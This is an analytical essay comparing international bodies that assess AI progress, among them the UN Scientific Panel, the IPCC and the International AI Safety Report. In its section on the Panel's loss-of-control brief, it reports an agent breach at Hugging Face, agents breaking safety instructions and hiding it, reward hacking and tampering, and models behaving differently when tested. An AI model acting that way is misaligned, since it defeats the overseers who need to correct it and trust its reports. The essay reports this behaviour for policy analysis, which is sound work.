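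Three people from the United Nations University nonetheless helped edit and draft the preliminary report, and nine rapporteurs came from five UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the three drafters answered to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters.

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The secretariat acknowledged, however, that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without the money or help in kind it received from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder. None of the three countries is home to many of the leading AI developers, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But a few donors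 could cripple the Panel by ending their support, without any state having to vote against it.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the Panel's claims to independence need more support. McNeil objects mainly to the Panel's assumptions, and thinks that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political, even if the review of evidence that follows is balanced. For example, the Panel warns that a handful of companies hold too much power over AI, but it also favours spreading AI quickly through investment that would depend heavily on those companies.

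Parts of the preliminary report support McNeil. The Panel assumes that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries. Experts with no connection to the UN might well have reached the same views, but a panel that the UN created will have trouble convincing sceptics of that.

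In its defence, the Panel says that its members act in a personal capacity and disclose their interests, and that the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. Ressa told reporters that their commitment was "to the facts, the evidence and to humanity" (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This is a reasonable answer to anyone who suspects officials of editing the findings, but it doesn't answer McNeil's point about assumptions. I doubt any procedure could, because every assessment has to start with some idea of what counts as a benefit.

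### Agreement without government approval

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point in it. In the disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). The panel gives no threshold for a broad consensus, so a reader can't tell whether 25 members or 39 supported a given sentence.

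Governments have no part in this stage, so a state cannot strike out a sentence it dislikes. Apparently, a single Panel member cannot do so either. The National reports that, according to Ressa, the Panel was deliberately cautious and required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. A finding that most experts accept may therefore be left out or weakened if agreement is not nearly unanimous.

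A rule like this is hardest to satisfy for statements about the future. Forty people are much less likely to agree on what year agents will complete month-long projects than on the best FrontierMath score, which was 88% and is a matter of record. Even the nine experts the OECD interviewed thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

The Panel's mandate covers scientific disagreements as well as consensus, so members could each give an estimate and publish the spread without having to agree. So far the Panel has mostly reported disagreements between studies. For example, it reported that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

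Gill claimed more for the report than its method allows when he described the realities it covers as "independently verified" in the United Nations press release. The Panel usefully reviewed other people's research, but it did not rerun the tests.

### Trajectories without dates

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026 covers seven domains, from AI science to child safety. Its account of where the technology is going consists of a few bullet points on possible future trajectories in the first domain. The Panel describes a shift from passive assistants to agents, held back by a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data, and lists developments in three stages.

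| Stage | What the Panel lists |
|---|---|
| Short term | Larger foundation models; mainstream use of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering; early agents handling real-world tasks |
| Medium term | Models of the world that can reason about cause and effect; coordinated networks of agents; AI integrated with robotics; mature tools for seeing what happens inside a model; established governance frameworks |
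| Long term | Agents that organise and improve themselves; exponential acceleration; AI deeply embedded as an economic actor; convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology |

None of the three stages has a date or a probability. None has a citation either, in a report with 386 references.

The lists come closest to a scenario, but the Panel offers no alternative scenario for comparison, and a ministry could not tell whether events had departed from the one it was given. The lists are not a projection, because they start from no measured trend and state no assumptions, and they are not a forecast, because nobody could score their accuracy.

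The order of the stages is also less informative than it looks. Most of the short-term list had already happened by July. The Panel cites a report that AI developers were using AI to generate 75% of their new code, and a benchmark on which agents beat human researchers at AI research tasks of up to two hours. Self-improving agents are on the long-term list, yet four months later METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. That is still some way from agents improving themselves without people, but one would expect to see it first. Nothing in the text would have shown an official that it was a mistake to read "long-term" as the late 2030s.

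A different problem with the medium-term list is that it puts governance frameworks beside better robots, which makes a political choice look like something that comes with time. Competition among companies may bring better robots, but governance frameworks will exist only if governments establish them.

News reports then turned the lists into predictions that the Panel had not made. In a story that The Straits Times ran as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, Reuters wrote that the preliminary report "expects" a shift to agents and "foresees" self-improving AI. Reuters also wrote that the complexity of AI's tasks was doubling every four to seven months, but the Panel had attributed that figure to one study of certain software tasks.

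The report makes one real projection, about the length of the tasks agents can complete. It lacks only a date, and the Panel could have calculated one, or a range, with simple arithmetic.

The Panel was much more willing to give figures for the economy. It reports estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. The conservative estimates are gains of under 1% over ten years. In the intermediate estimates, gross domestic product is 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Labour's share of income in this scenario drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks.

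The Panel also cites a survey that asked economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters about US productivity. The median forecast for 2030 was growth of 1.2% a year, or between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. The main text presents these figures as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote presents 1.2% as total productivity growth. The two interpretations differ greatly, because productivity would presumably grow somewhat without AI.

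Most of the disagreement in that survey was about what would happen within each scenario, so people who assumed the same AI progress still expected very different economies. Even if a finance ministry knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030, it would not know what wages or tax revenue to expect.

These passages show that the Panel can publish other people's dated, conditional estimates without recommending a policy. It could do the same with published forecasts of AI capabilities. The preliminary report gives governments good material for projecting AI progress but leaves most of that work to them.

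### What the Panel could not conclude

The Panel names seven areas, as examples, in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- how AI will affect jobs
- how far AI helps non-state groups to misuse chemical and biological technologies, and when that could lead to a deliberate pandemic
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals, which nobody measures to a common standard
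- the full effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to the disposal of hardware
- whether existing governance instruments work
- how AI's effects on individuals add up to effects on societies

The Panel's examples of unsettled questions don't include the pace of AI progress or the chance of losing control of AI agents. Both are at least as uncertain as AI's effect on jobs, and both matter more to a government deciding how soon to prepare. The omission doesn't mean the Panel thinks these questions are settled, since it was only giving examples, but a reader could easily get that impression.

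The Panel found over 40 types of AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments by companies, but little evidence of how well they work in practice. It also writes that most of the instruments needed already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. Both statements can be true, but the second is hard to support with so little evidence that existing instruments work. Until there is better evidence, the Panel can't tell a government what difference licensing or incident reporting would make to a projected risk, which is the kind of policy-relevant statement it exists to provide.

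### The September brief on loss of control

The Panel may also publish thematic briefs on subjects of its choice. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026, the week world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. It examines the breach at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, part of a series of events that ended only in July. To publish that quickly, the Panel released an "advance unedited version", which it can replace as it makes corrections.

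Bengio summarised the brief's framework in the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control:

1. An AI system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended.
2. It has the capability to pursue that goal.
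3. Its environment allows it to do so.

According to Bengio, the incident was a case of all three coming together in a real system outside the laboratory.

If all three conditions are necessary, removing any one of them would prevent the harm. The environment is the easiest to change, and the Panel's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel is more worried about the first condition. Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. One way this happens is through reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well in training in ways its designers did not intend. In reward tampering, the system interferes with the scoring itself.

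METR and Epoch AI measure the second condition, capability, which has been rising quickly. The Panel therefore doubts that a more secure environment will be enough. Safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

The Panel based its account of the incident on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It then considered how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People did stop the activity in this case, but the Panel concludes that this does not assure that they could control more capable systems.

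The Panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and a single incident would have been a poor basis for an estimate. One serious breach in 100 evaluations would suggest a much higher risk than one in 100,000, but outsiders generally don't know how many evaluations a company runs. According to the brief, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

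Even so, the September brief is closer to a projection than the July trajectories are. It starts from documented events and, assuming that agents become more capable, projects what the mechanism behind those events would lead to. But it doesn't include a quantity that anyone could track. The Panel could supply one by reporting, for example, how often agents in safety tests break explicit instructions and whether that rate rises or falls with each generation of models.

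The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, without making recommendations. The press release says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and quotes Qinghua Lu, a Panel member from Australia, as saying that existing safeguards need adapting and new ones need developing. Few ministers will object to that advice, but those who read only the press release will get a more alarming and more prescriptive message than those who read the brief's summary.

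### Capacity-building, and the report due in 2027

The second brief, published in November before the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, is about how countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), they can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data, and that tests developed with native speakers let countries check how systems perform locally.

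This partly answers McNeil, although a country that adapts an open model on rented computers still depends on whoever released the model and whoever owns the computers. Xinhua also reports the Panel's view that countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks". That applies to risks from the systems a country itself uses, but these routes offer little protection against the failures described in the September brief, which can cross borders.

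The Panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Before then it may issue more briefs. The subjects it has suggested include the environment, child safety, financial markets and whether governance instruments work, but not the pace of AI progress. Governments cannot edit the Panel's findings, but they could ask the Panel to cover that subject, because it has said that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

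## Other assessment bodies and the choice between speed and government approval

The Panel published its first brief about two months after the breach it examines, and no government had to approve the text. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for proposals to assess AI internationally, gives governments far more control. Delegates from its 195 member states review the summary of each major report line by line. Their agreement gives the findings unusual weight in later negotiations, but the need for it also lets a few determined governments delay the work.

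### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Hundreds of authors review existing studies and publish a full assessment every five to seven years. The main steps, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, are:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, who draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to go ahead and agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
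2. Governments, observers and the Bureau, which leads the scientific work, list possible authors. The Bureau chooses among them, aiming for a balance of disciplines, regions and gender.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors write a second draft and a first Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments review both.
5. The authors prepare final drafts, and governments comment on the summary again.
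6. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line.

A single round of review takes weeks. The IPCC (2026) gave experts from 10 August to 2 October 2026 to comment on the first draft of one of the three volumes of its next assessment. The authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies.

Governments negotiate the wording of only the summary, which is a small part of the report. In the IPCC's terms (2024), they "approve" the summary but "accept" the full report, which means they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line. Any change to the summary must be consistent with the full report, so delegates can weaken or delete a finding but are not supposed to add one that the chapters don't support.

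De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how governments handle a contested sentence. Delegates ask for changes, and the authors suggest wording that fits the evidence. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they may form a "huddle" to work on it. If many do, they move to a formal contact group led by two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If governments can't reach a compromise, they can record their disagreement or agree to delete the sentence.

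The authors have some power in these meetings too. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the assessment completed in 2014, recalls that delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became more cooperative.

### What approval buys and what it costs

A government that has approved a finding cannot easily dispute it in later treaty talks. IPCC findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C, and international courts have cited them, as Reuters reports in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Approval can also improve the text. De Pryck finds that most government comments make the summary clearer, although some are politically motivated.

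However, approval does not commit a government to anything. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then formally stated that it did not endorse all the report's findings. At that year's climate summit, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

One drawback of government approval is that it can weaken a report's content. In 2014 governments fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, because it had implications for the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that policymakers had in effect written the summary meant to inform them. Authors may also censor themselves beforehand to avoid a fight. Governments would dispute some graphs in an AI assessment too, and a chart of which countries own the world's computing power is an obvious candidate.

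Most of the delay arises outside the approval meeting, which usually lasts a week, or two if delegates meet online. Governments also control the timetable, and they decide by consensus. By April 2026 they had failed at five consecutive meetings to agree when to publish the next assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). One group wanted all three volumes in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Another, including Saudi Arabia, China, India, Russia and Kenya, wanted more time. At the fifth meeting, in Bangkok in March, delegates also could not approve the written reports of three previous sessions.

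Both sides have reasonable arguments. Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries wrote that separating UN policy from current science would undermine climate action, and criticised "entrenched interests", according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, told Reuters that a very fast process would not be inclusive. Scientists in poorer countries struggle to take time off for unpaid IPCC work or to publish research early enough for the authors to use it. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that governments agreed on a 2027 budget on 4 December 2026 but again postponed a decision on the timetable. Their next session is in Singapore in March.

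An AI assessment body could therefore hold a one-week approval meeting and still report reasonably quickly, as long as governments could not veto the timing of its reports. The IPCC's experience suggests that governments would ask for that veto.

### A report on which governments only advise

The International AI Safety Report is the main alternative to the IPCC's method. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the Panel, has led it throughout. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024. Experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD advised on the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which came out in January 2025.

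Within nine months, in October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued the first of two shorter Key Updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explaining that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Over the previous year, the leading 50% time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours. The second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

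The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The writers had by then produced an interim report, two full editions and two updates in 27 months. The IPCC's members spent about as long negotiating publication dates without reaching agreement. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the IPCC, because its assessments cover a much larger literature.

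Governments can influence the Safety Report but cannot block it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives its writers full discretion over the content, and they incorporate technical feedback from an Expert Advisory Panel "where appropriate". The panel includes nominees of China and 28 other countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The United States has no nominee, although American companies develop many of the systems under discussion. Several of those companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also reviewed the text.

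Governments cannot veto the Safety Report, but it is not fully independent of the British government. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute make up much of its secretariat, and the government holds the copyright. A change in the government's priorities could harm the report as much as a hostile vote could harm the Panel.

The Safety Report also lacks the government approval that the IPCC gets from its week in plenary. No minister has agreed to any sentence in it, so a government that dislikes a finding can ignore it without contradicting itself. Skipping that approval allowed the report to give governments a current account of AI capabilities at each summit, which an IPCC-style process would have struggled to do even once.

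### What the 2026 edition says about 2030

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues worked with the OECD on its four scenarios and drew on surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. The result contains projections and forecasts as well as scenarios, including these:

| Quantity | Figure for 2030 | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined software tasks that agents complete at 80% success | Several days long | Projection from a doubling time of seven months |
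| Computing power used to train the largest models | 125 times, or about 3,000 times, the current level | Projection from recent growth of about fivefold a year |
| Electricity supply needed for the largest training runs | 4 to 16 gigawatts | Projection from current growth |
| Accuracy on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems | 75%, with a 50% chance of reaching it | Forecast by experts |
| Share of US electricity used for AI | 7.4% | Forecast by experts, median |

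The two figures for computing power cannot cover the same period. Computing power that grows fivefold each year increases 125-fold in three years and about 3,100-fold in five. The smaller figure is in the key points that open the chapter, where a busy official is most likely to look, and the larger one is in the main text.

A second slip concerns efficiency. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year, then write that, at the upper end of the estimates, models could need 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. But a sixfold improvement every year would cut the requirement about 1,300-fold in four years. Their range implies only 1.8- to 3.2-fold a year. The error matters to regulators who decide which models to oversee by how much computing power went into training them, because it makes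 that measure look useful for longer than the estimates imply.

More than 100 experts contributed to the Safety Report, and these mistakes still got through. Delegates reading it line by line might have caught the first one, because they would have needed to know which number to give their ministers.

Publishing quickly did not keep the forecasts up to date, either. The Safety Report gave a 50% chance that the top FrontierMath score would reach 75% by 2030. Five months later, in July 2026, the Panel reported a top score of 88%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the forecast looks far too low.

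Another survey asked how likely it was that, within a few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters raised their estimate to 18%. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9, which is well short of the threefold speedup in the survey question but in the direction the superforecasters thought unlikely.

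The OECD gives no probabilities for its four scenarios, but it pairs each with a historical parallel. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960 at about 500 knots, or slow down, as the discovery of antibiotics did when the easy ones had been found and the rest were harder to find. It could also continue, as it did under Moore's law, the long doubling of computing power on chips, or accelerate, as it did in DNA sequencing. The parallels show that each path has occurred in some technology, but they don't show which one AI resembles.

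Even so, an official can get more from this chapter than from the undated trajectories that the Panel, co-chaired by Bengio, published five months later. This is probably because a writer on the Safety Report could cite a forecast and name its source without asking 40 people from 37 countries to endorse it.

### Proposals for who should assess AI

Bengio also co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the IPCC and similar bodies. The paper argued that some risks might require international action before they materialised, and that governments could hardly prepare without a widely accepted account of where AI was heading. Experts disagreed, and their disagreement might grow as the effects of AI became larger.

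Ho and colleagues acknowledged the idea's weaknesses. Climate scientists can resist political pressure partly because their discipline is large and settled. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. If governments nominated the experts, little would protect the findings from national interests. Ho and colleagues therefore called for a clear buffer between scientists and policymakers. They mentioned line-by-line approval as an option if legitimacy was the main concern, but concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that the pace of AI might require nimbler, less official panels. Within months, the Safety Report came close to this less official model.

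In 2024 Pouget, Dennis and colleagues suggested dividing the work between a UN panel and a narrower report on safety. Something like that division now exists. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of the Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN Panel. But the Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, which the Safety Report also covers. The Panel would have looked irrelevant if it had left that subject to others after the breach at Hugging Face.

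In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) calls the Safety Report the best available synthesis of the evidence but argues that nobody was forming a scientific consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on this task. The conference drew over 16,000 people in 2024, and researchers from many fields and countries already attend and use its online system to review one another's papers. The AI summits, by contrast, follow the politics of their participants. In 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke there about the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about safety.

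Bommasani takes from the IPCC the practice of reaching agreement through argument instead of votes and of expressing uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges. If "likely" always means at least a 66% chance, one ministry cannot read it as 55% while another reads it as 90%. Unlike the IPCC, the proposal does not include governments, so they would not gain the sense of ownership that comes from approving the findings. It also replaces one conflict of interest with another, since AI companies help fund NeurIPS and employ many of those who attend. Bommasani thinks that rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this conflict, but they seem a weak safeguard when reviewers are assessing whether their own employers should be slowed down.

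*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, gives less priority to agreement. It concerns risk models, which trace the steps from an AI capability to a harm and estimate the probability of each step. The researchers expect several independent models to be more useful than one. Similar answers from models with different assumptions should increase confidence, while comparing different answers shows which assumptions matter most.

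Models can also be useful when their totals disagree. Suppose the estimated yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks is 2 billion dollars in one model and 20 billion in another, but in both, repairing software faster would prevent more of the damage than tightening limits on access to AI. A government would know to work on faster repairs first, though not how much to spend.

Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and Jackson and colleagues point to this as a precedent. The method is poorly suited to AI catastrophes, because none has happened and so there are no outcomes to score the models against. For now, any weights would have to come from judgement. The method is better suited to projections of AI capability, since new test results arrive every few months.

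Participants in the workshop saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body to combine the models, but worried about pressure from governments and companies with an interest in low estimates. They thought that past IPCC reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. They generally agreed that assessors should revise their models when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates. The Safety Report's Key Updates and the Panel's briefs are steps toward such revisions.

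### Institutes that run their own tests

All these bodies depend on other people's measurements, and governments have begun to produce some of their own. By early 2025 the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The new name drops "safety" and describes agreeing on how to test AI, which is the work members can most easily do together.

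The institutes can help a government judge a projection by checking a company's or a non-profit's results. Some also build tests that are more realistic than the usual benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues cite the British institute's cyber ranges as a move towards real conditions. These are simulated computer networks in which an AI system tries to carry out an attack.

The British institute acknowledges that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a low score on a test for dangerous abilities is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them all may still be unable to help a novice do it. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise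 when someone is testing them, so a low score may mean only that the model behaved differently during the test.

The network also has fewer member countries than the bodies that would use its results. Most countries have no institute, and the countries that have one include those where leading developers are based. Scholefield and colleagues would give such a network the authority to oversee audits and pause development, which would require much more trust between its members than joint testing does.

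### Duplication or safeguard

Bommasani warns that parallel efforts, though usually harmless in research, can split consensus. A government that dislikes one assessment can quote another. The opposite view is that a second assessor may catch what the first missed, which fits the workshop's case for several models.

How much several assessment bodies reduce the risk of missing an error depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of three bodies has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in a projection. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If all three copy the projection from the same source without checking it, the chance is still 20%.

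The present arrangement is closer to the second case. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, represented the UN among the advisers to the Safety Report's first edition. The OECD interviewed experts from the British institute that helps run the Safety Report, and the Safety Report reproduces the OECD's scenarios. All three use METR's time horizons. If METR's tasks turned out to be a poor guide to real work, all three would share the error, and their agreement would have made it more convincing.

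The overlap is worth much more as protection against obstruction, because a single body with the IPCC's rules would have let governments block everything in one place. If the General Assembly let the Panel lapse in 2027, or Britain stopped supporting the Safety Report, governments would still have the other. The United States voted against the Panel's members and nominated nobody to the Safety Report's 2026 advisory group, but it can exchange test results through its own institute.

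On balance, several assessors are better than one, but another report on the same evidence would add little. The funding would do more good at institutes that repeat METR's measurements on different tasks and publish the results even when they differ from METR's. Projections should stay with experts who can revise them within weeks. Line-by-line government approval is better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as which tests count as evidence and what a given success rate means. Governments that had settled those questions in advance would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result.

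## Presentations to the United Nations

Scientists and campaigners have been putting projections of AI progress before UN delegates since at least 2015. They have used five main routes.

| Route | Who arranges it | What governments can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Side event | A country's mission to the UN, often with a UN agency or a non-profit | Attend or stay away; the event takes no decisions |
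| Briefing to the Security Council | The Council, usually at the suggestion of the member presiding that month | The 15 members can go on to adopt a statement or a binding resolution |
| Informal meeting of the General Assembly | The Assembly's president | All members can ask questions, but the meeting cannot adopt a resolution |
| Open letter | Anyone | Answer it or ignore it |
| Report from an advisory group | Whoever commissions the group | Take it up, if a member state or a UN organ puts it on an agenda |

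None of these routes obliges a government to act. A speaker's role also limits what they may ask for. Yoshua Bengio has addressed UN audiences as an expert invited by the Security Council and as co-chair of the Panel, and has advised a group of former General Assembly presidents. He joined a call for a treaty on AGI as an adviser, but declines to make recommendations as co-chair.

### A side event in 2015

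On 7 October 2015, Georgia's UN mission and UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice, hosted a side event in New York on international security and AI. The speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book about machines far more intelligent than people. Neither had an official role, and both wanted AI safety research to begin long before anyone could build such machines.

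Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed AI researchers, and the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by about 2040 to 2050. A diplomat who accepted that estimate had no pressing reason to call for new rules in 2015. UNICRI later opened a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague, which works largely on crime and policing.

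### Three briefings to the Security Council

The United Kingdom presided over the Security Council in July 2023 and called its first meeting on AI. The speakers included Secretary-General António Guterres, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Clark said that an AI system had learned to play the video game Breakout in 2013, and that by 2023 similar methods could beat military pilots in simulated combat and control the plasma in a fusion reactor. He asked governments to develop ways of testing AI systems and not to leave the technology to companies alone. Guterres supported a new UN body for AI, and three months later he convened the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

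In December 2024, under the American presidency, the UN Security Council heard Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. LeCun expected machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, but with designs very different from those of existing chatbots. In September 2025, under South Korea's presidency, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, another Stanford computer scientist, spoke at a debate open to UN members outside the Council. Choi was concerned that only a few countries and companies had the resources to build AI. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected any central control of AI by international bodies.

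Guterres also spoke at both of these later meetings. Of the six outside experts, four worked in the United States, one in China and one in Canada, and two worked for companies that build frontier models. Clark described a steep trend in 2023, and LeCun described the limits of the systems behind it in 2024. The Council had no procedure for judging which of them was closer to the truth, and it took no decision at any of the three meetings.

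### An open letter with 230 signatories

In September 2024, 230 political, business and academic figures wrote to the UN General Assembly's incoming president, Philémon Yang of Cameroon. They warned that many unregulated versions of AGI could be on the internet within the decade, according to *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), an announcement by The Millennium Project, the Washington non-profit that organised the letter. They were concerned about AI that could rewrite its own code and keep becoming more intelligent until people lost control of it.

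The signatories asked for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI. They wanted it to create a "committee of the willing" to draft a convention, with one section on existing kinds of AI and another on AGI. That convention could lead to a UN agency.

They had sent the request to the Assembly's president, Yang, who chaired its meetings but had no power to call a special session. Yang could at most have encouraged member states to ask for one.

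### The Council of Presidents

In October 2024 the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, meeting in Seoul, called for a panel of experts to advise the Assembly on AGI. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, became the panel's chair.

The Council of Presidents is an association of former UN General Assembly presidents, founded in 1992, and is not a UN organ. It cannot vote in the Assembly or put anything on its agenda. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), a post on the futurist David Wood's blog, likens it to Britain's House of Lords, but the association has less power than the Lords, which can delay legislation.

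In the United Nations' *Observer status in the General Assembly for the Council of Presidents* (2009), Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine asked the Assembly to grant observer status to the council, an association of former Assembly presidents. Delegates raised legal questions, and some suggested finding other ways to use the former presidents' experience, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. The association still hoped for observer status in April 2025, when 14 former presidents met in Bratislava.

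Slovakia, which hosted the meeting, then had the meeting's declaration circulated as a General Assembly document, which gave it a UN reference number but no endorsement. The declaration, sent to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (Galbavy, 2025), is mostly about matters other than AI, including the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan. One paragraph welcomes the AGI panel's interim report and asks that the final version be sent to the Assembly's president for "consideration and further action".

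Besides Glenn and Bengio, the nine-member AGI panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Lan Xue, a Chinese scholar of public policy; and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who funds work on AI safety. Under the panel's terms of reference, its report "should stress the urgency" of dealing with AGI. The members may well have been right that it was urgent, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had been free to conclude otherwise.

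### "Within this decade" or "within 5 years"

The final report, published on 28 May 2025, defined AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on most cognitive tasks. According to its Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), all the panel's experts believed that AGI might well be developed within this decade.

People often quote the forecast as "within five years". That wording comes from slides by Glenn (2025), in *Future of AGI*, dated the following month. In mid-2025, five years away was nearly the same as the end of the decade, but the deadline in a five-year forecast seems to move later each time someone repeats it.

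The experts' forecast that AGI "might well" arrive by 2031 is as vague as the OECD's "plausible". Nobody will be able to score it, because the absence of AGI in 2031 would not prove it wrong.

Glenn's slides list four grounds for the forecast:

- many experts use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training, to predict AGI before 2030
- investment in AI research and development is about ten times that in the Manhattan Project
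- AGI is the main goal of the leading AI companies
- expert estimates of the time remaining have fallen from decades to single-digit years

The money and the goals show how hard companies are trying, which is relevant but only weak evidence of when they will succeed. Scaling laws can predict how much a model's test errors will fall, but nobody knows what error rate would amount to AGI. The change in expert opinion is better evidence, although experts who read the same trend charts will tend to change their views in the same direction.

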